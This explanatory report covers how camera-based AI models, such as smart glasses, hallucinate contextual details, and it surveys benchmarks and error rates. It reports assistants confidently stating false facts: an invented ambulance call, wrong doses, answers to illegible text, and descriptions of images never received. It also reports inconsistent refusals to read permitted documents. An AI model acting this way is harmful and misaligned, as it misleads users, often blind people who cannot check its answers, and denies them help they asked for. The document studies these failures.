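# Hallucination in grounded assistants: how language models misread their surroundings and how sensors are used to check them

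## What is a grounded assistant, and what does it mean for it to misread its context?

A grounded assistant is a language model that uses camera images or other sensor data to answer questions about a physical setting or act in one. It may run in smart glasses, a phone, a headset, a car or a robot. Most grounded assistants use a vision-language model, which takes images or video frames as well as text. For example, someone wearing smart glasses can ask which of two jars holds the cumin, which way the station is or what to do next in a recipe, and hear a spoken reply.

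A grounded assistant's reply depends on contextual details, which are statements about the present situation, such as which object is in view, where it is, what position it is in, or how far a task has got. The assistant misreads its context when it gets one of these details wrong. Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a fluent statement that a model's input does not support. In a grounded assistant, it means a false contextual detail.

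One such failure happened during a live demonstration at Meta's Connect conference on 17 September 2025. Meta was showing Live AI, a feature of its Ray-Ban Meta camera glasses that gives the assistant a continuous stream from the camera, so the wearer can hold a conversation without repeating a wake phrase. According to UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025), the chef Jack Mancuso started a session in a kitchen on Meta's campus, and the assistant's first reply complimented the soy sauce and other ingredients in front of him. When Mancuso asked what to do first to make a Korean-inspired steak sauce, the assistant repeatedly replied, "You've already combined the base ingredients". *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo* (Lutz, 2025) reported that Mancuso had not yet started the sauce.

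Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, blamed the Wi-Fi. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, later said on Instagram that the venue's loudspeakers had carried Mancuso's wake phrase, which started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. He said Meta had routed the campus's Live AI traffic to a development server to isolate the demonstration, and the traffic from all those glasses overwhelmed that server.

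That account explains why something went wrong, but not why Live AI made a specific false statement about the cooking. An overloaded server would ordinarily send late or broken replies, or none. UploadVR speculated that the failing server may have returned stored responses from a rehearsal, or that Meta may have partly faked the demonstration. Bosworth also argued that a room with as many as 3,000 radios running at once does not resemble ordinary use, and UploadVR's reviewer had found that Live AI worked as described in other settings. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how often the product errs.

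This example shows how hard such a failure can be to notice. The sentence about the base ingredients was fluent and specific, and a listener had to see the kitchen to know it was wrong. By contrast, when Zuckerberg tried four times at the same keynote to answer a video call through another pair of glasses, everyone in the hall could tell that the call had failed.

The second case comes from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which supervises both privacy and AI. On 19 November 2026 it announced the results of a study of six pairs of AI camera glasses on sale in the Netherlands. It ran the tests in September and October, and its full report, *RAN special: AI-camerabrillen onder de loep*, is dated 18 November (anoni.net community, *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses*, 2026). The authority tested two of the six pairs extensively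 in simulated situations where people's safety was at stake (Leudal.nieuws.nl, *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af*, 2026). In one simulation, a tester asked for advice on resuscitating someone, and one pair replied several times that an ambulance was already on its way, although nobody had contacted the emergency services. *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) pointed out that a wearer who hears this may wrongly conclude that there is no need to call 112, the European emergency number.

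The glasses also misread medicine leaflets and misinterpreted extreme weather warnings. One pair gave dating advice to an adult who expressed interest in a minor, which concerns missing safeguards more than a misread scene. The authority advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for now. It acknowledged that they can be valuable to people who are partially sighted or have difficulty reading, but stressed that these users need reliable technology too. The people who benefit most from a spoken description of their surroundings are also the least able to notice when it is wrong.

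The authority said it named no brands because it had examined only a sample, and the news reports don't give the number of trials. The ambulance replies show that a product on sale can repeatedly make a dangerous error within one conversation. Estimating an error rate would require larger, controlled tests.

### How a scene reaches the model

A camera may record 30 frames a second. The assistant's software typically keeps only some of them, often about one a second, and shrinks each one. An image encoder, a neural network that turns pictures into numbers, divides the frame into square patches and converts each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A further layer converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for pieces of text. The results are image tokens, and they stand in the same sequence as the tokens of the user's question. The model then builds its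 reply one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution of this form:

P(next token | question, image tokens, any sensor readings, reply so far)

The image tokens shift the probabilities of words, but the model can still produce a word that the surrounding text makes very likely when the picture shows something else.

Sampling and shrinking video frames both discard information. At one frame a second, a pinch of salt that takes half a second to add can fall between two frames. But developers have a strong reason to keep frames few and small, or to drop old ones, because video uses many tokens. A 336 × 336 pixel frame divided into 14 × 14 pixel patches yields 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens, so a minute of video at one frame a second yields 34,560.

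Shrinking an image can also make small print unreadable. According to Lutz, the camera in the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses has 12 megapixels. If a developer shrank such a photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, fewer than one pixel in a hundred would remain. With a lens that covers about 100 degrees, the image would have little more than three pixels per degree. A letter 1.5 millimetres high, on a leaflet 40 centimetres away, spans about a fifth of a degree, which is less than one pixel. This calculation is illustrative and doesn't describe a particular product. Many current models accept larger images, and software can crop to the relevant part, but sharper images use more tokens and take more time.

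The model receives position, motion and depth readings only if the developer passes them in separately. A phone may hold a satellite fix accurate to a few metres, a compass heading and a log of the last hour's calls, while the model answering the user receives only one photograph and one question. The simplest way to pass in a reading is to write it into the prompt as text, for example "heading 270 degrees, standing still". A developer can also let the model request a reading by calling another program, or train an additional encoder for a signal such as depth.

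Raw sensor readings rarely suit a text prompt. If a motion sensor reports six numbers 200 times a second, a specialised program has to reduce those 1,200 numbers a second to something like "the wearer has stopped walking". Some designs store these results in a measured state, a time-stamped record of what sensors and specialised programs report, kept outside the language model.

The route may also include a remote server. The anoni.net community reported that all the AI features the Dutch authority tested process data on external servers. A current view of the scene therefore depends on the network and on a server with spare capacity. This suggests another possible cause of the Meta failure, which neither Bosworth nor UploadVR mentions. The overloaded server may have lost the newest frames but still run the model. The model would then have based its reply on the spoken question, on old images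 or none, and on how recipes usually go. Bosworth's explanation fits this possibility about as well as it fits a stored rehearsal.

### Four kinds of contextual detail

Contextual details fall into four kinds, each with its own typical mistakes and its own means of checking:

- Object identity is which thing, or which kind of thing, is present: "the jar in your hand is cumin".
- Location is where a person or object is, on a map or relative to other things: "you are on platform 4".
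- Pose is the position and orientation of a camera, device or object, or the arrangement of a person's limbs: "your left arm is straight".
- Task progress is which steps of a procedure somebody has completed: "the yeast is already in the dough".

Location and pose overlap, because a rigid object's pose includes both its position and its rotation, each described by three numbers. The difference matters when, for example, an assistant correctly identifies the street corner where a pedestrian is standing but assumes they are facing north when they are facing south. The instruction "turn left" then sends them the wrong way.

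Task progress is the hardest of the four to read from a picture, because it depends on what has already happened and a picture shows only what is there now. A bowl of flour looks much the same before and after someone stirs in the salt. The Meta and Dutch errors both concern task progress, since combining the ingredients is a step in a recipe and calling an ambulance is a step in an emergency. A camera pointed at a patient cannot show whether anyone has called an ambulance. The call log on the wearer's phone could show whether the wearer had, but not whether a bystander had.

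### Four ways of getting a detail wrong

An assistant can misperceive an object that is plainly in view. For example, it might describe a box of 1,000-milligram tablets as a box of 500-milligram tablets. A sharper image or a second look may correct the error.

A grounded assistant can also invent something that no part of its input shows. The ambulance is an example, judging by the published accounts. A better camera would not have helped, because there was no ambulance to photograph. The assistant needed either a record of the call or a rule against reporting a call it had no record of.

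Some details are correct when the camera captures them but false by the time the user hears them. If a reply takes two seconds and the wearer walks at 1.4 metres a second, the wearer covers nearly three metres, and a doorway described as "just ahead" may already be behind. Turning the head is enough to make "on your left" wrong. Engineers call the movement of the camera, and so of the wearer, vehicle or robot that carries it, ego-motion. An assistant may also describe a hob as cold from an image taken before someone switched it on.

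The remaining kind of error starts with a false assumption in the user's question. For example, a wearer looks at two switches and asks which one turns off the gas, when neither does. An assistant that picks one is wrong even if it described both switches accurately while composing its reply, because it should have said that neither switch turns off the gas.

Mancuso's question at Connect had no such flaw. He asked what to do first, which correctly implied that he hadn't done anything yet, and the reply contradicted this. It is unclear from the published facts whether the assistant misperceived the bottles and bowls, made something up, or relied on an outdated view in the form of a stored response.

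A statement can also lack support and happen to be true. If a bystander had quietly phoned for help, the sentence about the ambulance would have been correct by luck, and the assistant would have been no more reliable. A model can also read its input correctly and still give the user a false detail because the instrument is at fault, as when it faithfully repeats a faulty satellite reading that puts the user one street away.

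### Sound reasoning from a wrong detail

A false detail causes harm through the steps that follow from it. Suppose an adult has taken four paracetamol tablets today and asks the assistant how many more are allowed. A common limit for adults is 4,000 milligrams in 24 hours. The assistant reads the strength on the box as 500 milligrams per tablet, calculates that the person has taken 2,000 milligrams, and answers that four more tablets are allowed. The reasoning is valid, but each tablet contains 1,000 milligrams, so the person has already reached the limit and four more would bring the total to twice that amount.

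A person or a second language model that saw only the written reasoning, and not the picture, would find no mistake in it. The faulty step is the claim "these tablets are 500 milligrams each". A claim is one checkable statement taken from a draft answer. Finding the fault requires a checker, a program that compares a claim with evidence other than the model's own text. Here, that evidence could be a close-up of the label or the barcode on the box.

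### Instruments that supply other evidence

For claims about the surroundings, six instruments provide much of that evidence:

- An object detector is a program that finds objects in an image and returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each.
- A depth sensor measures the distance to surfaces, for instance by timing reflected light, and so can tell a toy car nearby from a real one far off when both fill the same part of a picture.
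- An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rate of turn many times a second, and software adds up the readings to estimate movement, along with their small errors.
- Satellite positioning calculates a receiver's place on Earth from the arrival times of radio signals, usually to within a few metres under open sky and much less well indoors.
- Visual odometry estimates how a camera has moved by tracking how fixed points in the scene shift from one frame to the next.
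- A body-pose estimator marks joints such as the shoulder, elbow and wrist in an image, from which software can calculate whether an arm is bent.

Together, these instruments cover object identity, location and pose, but none of them measures task progress directly. To establish that a cook has combined the ingredients, a developer has to gather evidence over time, such as a detector's record that the soy sauce bottle moved to the bowl and a kitchen scale's record that the bowl then got heavier.

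## How often do assistants get the context wrong?

Neither the Meta demonstration nor the Dutch tests gave an error rate. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed figures from daily life. For two weeks, 20 blind and low-vision people, who often cannot check a picture by looking at it, used a phone app. The researchers compared what the app told them with the photographs they had taken.

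### Two weeks of everyday use

The app, VisionPal, worked much like the commercial apps Seeing AI and Be My AI. The user took a photograph, received a one-sentence description and could then ask questions about the picture. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the descriptions and answers. The study ran from October to December 2024, so the model it tested is several generations behind those of late 2026. Participants made 551 diary entries and asked a total of 626 follow-up questions in 375 of them.

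The researchers gave a description 3 points if it had no hallucinations, 2 if it had one and 1 if it had more. The average score was 2.9, and 92% of the descriptions had no hallucinations. In an earlier diary study by the same group, an older captioning program averaged 1.96 out of 3.

The answers to follow-up questions were much less accurate. The researchers set aside 77 questions that the photograph could not settle, for instance because it was too blurred. The other 549 had these outcomes:

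| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Correct but incomplete | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Wholly false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Declined | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored, or no reply because of a technical fault | 22 | 4.0% |

The app gave a partly or wholly false answer to 22.2% of all the questions, or 26% of the 468 it answered.

The gap between descriptions and answers probably arises partly because a one-sentence description can cover whatever is largest and clearest in the photograph, while a question is about the detail the user needs, which may be a cooking time in small print. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the gap also arises because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate a plausible answer above an admission of uncertainty.

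Text and graphics caused the most trouble. Of the 156 questions participants asked about them, the app gave answers containing false information to 54 (34.6%) and declined 28, so 42% of the answers it gave were at least partly false. The mistakes included wrong addresses, cooking times and medicine doses, such as confusing 100 mg with 200 mg. The app also gave false answers to about a third of the 21 questions about where something was. It did better on visible features such as colour, where 77% of its answers were fully correct.

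The app's refusals did little to prevent these errors. When it refused to read text, it was mostly because the content seemed sensitive, and it was inconsistent about this. It read one participant a letter with details of his salary but refused to read similar correspondence for another. When text was illegible, the app tended to answer confidently anyway.

Participants still rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 4.13 for satisfaction. They typically gave low trust ratings when someone could check the answer immediately. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould, and the app said it had none, but a friend nearby could see the mould. Without the friend, the participant might have rated that answer highly. The trust score therefore reflects how convincing the app was as well as how accurate.

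The study had only 20 participants, all of whom had used such apps before. The researchers had also told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone, which may have kept some risky questions out of the diary.

### Easy questions, asked many times

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google, November 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy, 316 of which come with an image.

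The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, layout or other details but require the same skill. In one family, every picture shows words in coloured letters. One version asks for the colour of the second letter in each word, another for the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and another for the colour of every vowel.

Each model answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of single tries that are right. The researchers also calculated a much stricter score, the chance that a model gets all four versions right four times each, which makes 16 correct answers without a miss. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

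C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four items from *n*. With one mistake in six, this gives 5/15, or one third. The model is right 83% of the time on that question, but it gets through four tries without a mistake only a third of the time. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the family's score.

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the strict score they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A leading model can therefore be expected to make at least one mistake in 16 tries on about one family in seven.

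The strict average is higher than the roughly 60% that evenly spread mistakes would have produced, because mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Asking again can reveal an inconsistent answer, but not one that is wrong every time. Asking a different model may not help either. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although failures on the other three were rare.

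The strict score matters to people who rely on an assistant all day because they ask similar things repeatedly under changing conditions. A blind person who has the assistant read a pill organiser every morning needs the right answer every time, including when the light is poor or the box is upside down, and one correct reading doesn't show that the assistant is that reliable.

An assistant with a high single-try score can still make frequent errors over a day. If someone asks 50 different questions a day and the assistant is right 97% of the time, it will give one or two wrong answers on an average day, and only about 22% of days (0.97⁵⁰) will pass without any. The user has no way of knowing which answers are wrong. Users may also become less likely to catch errors as errors become rarer. One participant in the diary study gradually stopped cross-checking the app as correct answers built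 up.

Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers in the exam came from errors in visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, an AI model, classified the mistakes, and a second model put the visual share at 72%. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A user would find it hard to notice an error this small, for example if the assistant reported six steps ahead when there were five.

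People working without calculators or other tools got 91% of the original exam questions right on one attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores. Before the researchers removed the harder questions, people did best on pictures and worst on arithmetic and symbol puzzles, while the models showed the opposite pattern.

When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 points on vision. An assistant that has to reply within a second or two may not have time for high-effort reasoning, and at low effort the top five models' average strict score falls from 85.8% to about 75%. Smaller and cheaper models do far worse. Even at high effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 69% on a single try and 19% on the strict score.

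### Harder tests of sight

Models score much lower on *HumanSightBench*, another benchmark from November 2026. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) gathered images from the web and wrote 2,876 short questions about them. They kept a question only if three adults each answered it correctly within 60 seconds, then removed questions that were too easy for models.

Eight models had three tries at each question and earned the point if any answer was correct. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 65.6% overall. The best scores by category were 27.5% for counting, 45.3% for reading text in an image, and 56.5% for working out which way something faces or how a scene looks from another viewpoint. In one picture, a comic-style speech bubble contained the nonsense word "cirto". Four leading models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries.

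GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8% on Humanity's First Exam with one try per question. The 31-point difference comes largely from the choice of questions, and Su and colleagues warn that their scores are not estimates of how often models err in everyday life. The benchmark is more useful for finding weak spots, such as counting.

### Pictures taken from glasses

People usually frame photographs less carefully with smart glasses than with a phone, and the object they ask about may fill only a small part of the view. For *SUPERGLASSES*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,422 photographs taken with three brands of smart glasses and paired each with a question and a reference answer. They tested 26 model configurations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 43.0% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 41.9%, and the researchers' own agent, SuperLens, 44.1%. Newer models would probably do better.

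Some of these errors come from missing knowledge rather than from misreading the scene. Many questions require outside facts, as when a wearer asks who designed a monument that the assistant can recognise but knows little about. Even on questions that needed no web search, though, GPT-4o was right only 49.9% of the time and SuperLens 55.8%, so missing facts explain only part of the result. The researchers also shrank the photographs before testing, leaving about an eighth of the pixels in an average picture, which may have made small print harder to read.

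Web search can make an assistant less accurate if the assistant doesn't pick out the right object first. SuperLens uses a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 32.8% without search. When the researchers made that model search the web with the whole photograph for every question, its score fell to 19.5% because much of what came back was irrelevant. SuperLens searches only when it needs to, and it first uses an object detector to cut out the relevant part of the picture. In a version that searched by image alone, the detector raised the score from 36.6% to 42.6%.

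Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Co-Pilot*, built an assistant for smart glasses and examined a set of its failures. They found four main types:

- Perception errors, such as misreading a game board or misplacing an object in a cluttered scene.
- Intent errors, such as choosing the wrong tool or misunderstanding what the wearer meant by "this".
- Tool errors, such as a request to another program that left out necessary information.
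- Memory errors, in which the assistant's summary of earlier events omitted something relevant.

Perception and intent errors were the most common, especially in poor light or when the wearer's head moved quickly. The paper gives no counts or rates. An intent error can produce a true statement about the wrong thing, for example when a wearer points at one bottle and hears the expiry date of the bottle beside it. Memory errors particularly affect task progress, since an assistant that has lost the record of a step may tell a cook to add the salt again.

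The same assistant completed 98.5% of simple tasks, such as looking up the calories in an apple or setting a reminder. It also gave sound advice in 49 of 50 board games, where a separate program read the board and accepted a change only after enough video frames agreed. Its component for answering questions about first-person video did much worse, scoring 40.9% on a multiple-choice test about long recordings of daily life and 46.2% on another about clips of people's actions. A high completion rate on well-defined tasks is poor evidence that an assistant can answer open questions about what the wearer has been doing.

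### Why the percentages cannot be compared directly

The studies differ in who chose the questions, where the images came from and how they treat an assistant that declines to answer:

| Study | Questions | Images | Declining to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues | Asked by blind and low-vision users during their day | Users' own phone photographs | Has its own category |
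| Kelly and colleagues | Written by researchers, who kept those that at least one model had failed | Mostly AI-generated pictures, plus diagrams, screenshots and photographs | Counts as a failure |
| Su and colleagues | Written by annotators, minus those that models found too easy | Pictures from the web | Earns no credit |
| Jiang and colleagues | Written for a benchmark, often with several steps | Photographs from smart glasses | Earns no credit |
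| Yang and colleagues (task trials) | Tasks designed by the researchers | Live view from smart glasses | Counts as an incomplete task |

Testing models on questions that models have failed before makes a test more informative about their weaknesses, but it also makes them score lower than they would in ordinary use. Using generated images can raise scores, because these images are usually sharp and well framed, while a blind person's photograph may cut off half the label.

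How refusals are counted can change an assistant's score. In the diary study, the error rate is 22% if only false answers count, and 37% if refusals, ignored questions and technical faults count too. In Humanity's First Exam, counting refusals as failures lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Either method can be valid. For someone checking a medicine, a refusal is much safer than a false dose, but for someone trying to find the right platform before a train leaves, it may be nearly as bad as a wrong answer.

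A model's score depends on the test. GPT-4o gave fully correct answers to 57% of the questions in the diary study but only 42% in SUPERGLASSES. The gap between the diary study's 57% and a newer model's 97% on Humanity's First Exam therefore reflects differences between the tests as well as progress between the models.

Comparisons within a single test are safer than comparisons between tests, and some weaknesses appear in several tests. Of the common tasks in the diary study, reading text had the highest error rate, and it was also among the weakest skills in HumanSightBench. Counting and judging direction were weak in both November 2026 benchmarks. A developer deciding which claims to check first could reasonably start with printed numbers, counts and directions.

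## Why does a model describe objects that are not there?

In HumanSightBench, four leading models read the nonsense word "cirto" as "grito", a real word that looks much like it. The error shows the effect of the language prior, a model's tendency to favor words that are likely given its training text, whatever the camera shows. This tendency is often useful. If a thumb covers the end of a label that begins "parace", the word is very probably "paracetamol". But the same tendency can lead a model to describe an object when the picture contains little evidence for it, or even evidence against it.

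### How an expected word wins

The probability of each possible next word comes from a score, which depends on both the image tokens and the text so far.

Suppose someone wearing smart glasses asks what is to the right of the keyboard on a desk, and it is a stapler. The reply so far reads "To the right of the keyboard is a". In training text, "mouse" follows words like these far more often than "stapler" does. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that only these two words compete, and that each word's score is the sum of a language part and an image part. (A real network mixes the two through many layers and keeps no separate totals.) The probability of "mouse" is then

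P(mouse) = e^score(mouse) / (e^score(mouse) + e^score(stapler))

The scores in this table are made up:

| Picture | "mouse" (language + image) | "stapler" (language + image) | Likelier word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 5 = 6 | "stapler", 88% |
| Blurred | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | "mouse", 88% |
| None | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 0 = 1 | "mouse", 95% |

The language scores alone favour "mouse" over "stapler" by a factor of e³, or about 20 to 1, so the picture has to favour "stapler" by more than that to change the answer, which a sharp picture does but a blurred one doesn't. Once "mouse" is in the reply, it influences the next words, and the assistant may go on to describe the mouse's cable.

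The model gives its answer a probability of 88% with both the sharp and the blurred picture. That number measures how likely the model rates a word compared with the alternatives, not whether the rating came from the picture or from the text. If most desks have a mouse beside the keyboard, "mouse" will be right most of the time, but the wearer asked about this particular desk.

Real models behave in a similar way. In *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected more than four thousand mentions of objects in captions by LLaVA-1.5, an older open vision-language model. They tried to tell real objects from invented ones using three measures of the model's confidence: the word's probability, its lead over the next most likely word, and how widely the model spread probability over all possible words.

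Together, the three measures had an AUROC of only 0.70 to 0.73. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen invented object as riskier than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The object's category and its position in the caption scored 0.794 without any information about the model's confidence. Invented objects therefore follow regular patterns, as one would expect if they come from a prior.

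The researchers also examined the model's attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They took 180 objects that the model had described correctly, covered each one in the picture, and compared the result with covering an equally large area elsewhere. The caption stayed the same. When the object was covered, the share of attention going to the image fell from 26% to 21% in one part of the network, and the share going to the word being formed and the text just before it rose by 12 percentage points in another.

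A simple classifier that used the full attention pattern and the confidence measures scored between 0.927 and 0.939 across six older model configurations. A model can therefore contain signs that a word lacks visual support even when the word's probability looks normal. Reading those signs requires access to the model's internal workings, which developers who use a commercial model over the internet usually don't have.

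### Taking the picture away

One way to measure the influence of the text is to ask the same question with and without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) formalises this as a comparison between M(*x*, *q*), a model's answer to question *q* about image *x*, and M(∅, *q*), its answer to the question alone. If the model describes visual details in both cases, its answer with the image may also rest on the text. This is indirect evidence, because a model can use an image well and still be able to guess the answer without it.

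Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, ran this comparison on questions about traffic. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 camera frames and 20,498 questions with answers, and they used it to test 12 vision-language models from 2024 or earlier. Each model received the original pictures, pictures with 15 kinds of damage (such as fog, darkness, motion blur and a failed camera), and entirely black pictures. These are the shares of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about how a road user was moving, where picking at random would score about 33%:

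| Model | Original picture | Black picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People scored 93.3% with the original pictures. Four of the seven models did about as well with a black picture as with a real one, while the other three scored 20 to 37 percentage points lower with the black picture. The larger Qwen2-VL model's score fell far more than the smaller one's, so models in the same family can differ in how much they rely on text. A score below 33% may also mean that a model often declined to choose, which would be the right response to a black picture.

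The models could beat chance without a picture because the questions contained clues. Each one named the camera and gave the object's coordinates in the frame, and a car at the edge of a side camera's view tends to move differently from one straight ahead. Xie and colleagues also drew their questions from a dataset in which about 79% of the answers about the car's own next move were "going straight". They rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but models could still benefit from having learned how traffic usually behaves.

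Open-ended questions gave a similar result. When GPT-4o was given only black images, it kept about 95% of its score for planning and for predicting what other road users would do. Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, graded the answers for correctness, coherence and quality of explanation. Such a grader can give marks for general advice, like keeping a safe distance, in almost any traffic.

Damaging the pictures made people much less accurate but hardly changed the scores of most models. Given the results with black pictures, part of this stability is better explained by answers that never depended much on the picture than by robustness.

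When Xie and colleagues mentioned the damage in the question, several models began to reply that they could not tell. GPT-4o's accuracy then fell by about 4 to 14 percentage points for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage. GPT-4o could take the damage into account but rarely did so unprompted. The two LLaVA-1.5 models identified fog and blur fairly well when asked directly, but still answered "going ahead" to the traffic questions whatever the picture contained.

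Newer models also describe pictures they haven't received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 visual questions from 20 subject areas, with no image attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that researchers often add in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates.

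The same researchers measured how much of a model's benchmark accuracy survives without images:

share retained = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

A model that scores 80% with images and 60% without them retains 75% of its score. Four models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, retained 70% to 80% on average across six widely used benchmarks. Much of this retained score is due to the benchmarks themselves. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions from one chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out questions, it scored higher than both the leading models and the average radiologist. The model never received the X-rays, so the wording of the questions must have revealed many of the answers.

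The high retention figures therefore don't prove that these models ignore pictures when they have them. The invented descriptions are more worrying for a grounded assistant, because if a photograph fails to upload, the wearer may hear a detailed description instead of an error message. This could have happened in Meta's failed demonstration if the overloaded server had lost the camera frames.

Removing the picture also can't show whether a model follows the picture or its expectation when the two conflict. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContraSense, a benchmark for this made of images that deliberately break common expectations. The paper, dated November 2026, concludes that current models still struggle with these images.

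### Counting invented objects

Two older measures remain in common use. CHAIR, from 2018, stands for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It comes in two versions:

CHAIR per mention = mentions of absent objects / all mentions of objects

CHAIR per sentence = sentences that mention an absent object / all sentences

POPE, from 2023, stands for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation. Instead of letting the model describe the picture freely, a tester asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a kettle in the image?", some about objects that are present and some about objects that aren't. The tester can then calculate the model's accuracy and how often it wrongly says yes:

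false-yes rate = "yes" answers about absent objects / questions about absent objects

Suppose an assistant describes a kitchen counter in four sentences and mentions ten objects. Two of them, a kettle and a spoon, are not there, and both appear in the last sentence. CHAIR is 2/10 = 20% per mention and 1/4 = 25% per sentence. A tester then asks about three objects that are on the counter and three that aren't (a kettle, a toaster and a blender). The assistant says yes to the three that are there and to the kettle, so its accuracy is 5/6 = 83% and its false-yes rate is 1/3 = 33%.

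A description can get a better CHAIR score by being shorter or by listing more obvious objects. If the assistant had stopped after three sentences, it would have scored 0%, even if it had left out the knife that the wearer needed to know about. Adding ten obvious objects to the full description would have halved the rate per mention to 10% without removing either mistake. This is why Yang and colleagues also reported caption length when they tested a method for rewriting suspect mentions. At a setting chosen to leave 90% of true mentions unchanged, the method cut CHAIR by 37% per mention and 30% per sentence without making the captions shorter.

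POPE covers only the objects that the tester thinks to ask about, so it missed the spoon in the example. A model may also deny that an object is present when asked directly and still mention it in a longer answer.

Both measures cover only whether an object is present, not its position, number or condition, or what anyone has done with it. The sentence "You've already combined the base ingredients" could score perfectly on both even if nobody had combined them, since all the ingredients may well have been on the counter.

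### Contradicting the scene

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better perception would be enough to prevent models from inventing objects. It used 12 language models as planners for a household robot in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. In the main experiment, the models received no picture, only an instruction and a written list of the objects in the scene with their current and possible states. They had to turn these into goals such as "the soap is inside the washing machine". A poor camera or image encoder cannot explain a mistake in this test, because the list described exactly what was there.

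The researchers created four kinds of mismatch between the instruction and the scene, with 2,574 test cases in all:

- Distractor: the instruction mentions something absent that the task doesn't need, as in "Place books on the shelf. Be sure not to bump into the printer" when there is no printer.
- Missing object: the list lacks something the task needs, such as the books.
- Synonym: the list uses another name for an object, such as "pail" where the instruction says "bucket".
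- Contradiction: the list comes from an unrelated scene and contains none of the objects the task needs.

This table gives CHAIR per mention in VirtualHome for five of the models:

| Model | Unaltered | Distractor | Missing object | Synonym | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
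| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues report an increase to as much as 40 times the rate for unaltered cases. Such multiples depend heavily on how small the baseline is. GPT-4o's rate rose 37-fold and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 72-fold, while Llama 3 8B's rose only about tenfold but still ended higher than either. The percentages better show how often a robot would receive a plan involving something that doesn't exist.

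In the synonym results, the researchers counted "bucket" as a hallucination if the list said "pail". The difference matters for a robot whose software looks up objects by exact name, but an assistant that said "bucket" would not be telling a person anything false. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 31% hallucination rate here is therefore a poor measure of how often it would mislead someone wearing smart glasses.

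Errors are more serious when the instruction contradicts the scene. In a room containing only a table and a plate, the correct response to "put soap into the washing machine" is to say that it can't be done, but most models produced a plan anyway. When the researchers removed both the soap and the washing machine from a laundry scene, models tended to invent the machine but not the soap. A language prior would produce this result because laundry instructions and washing machines often occur together in text.

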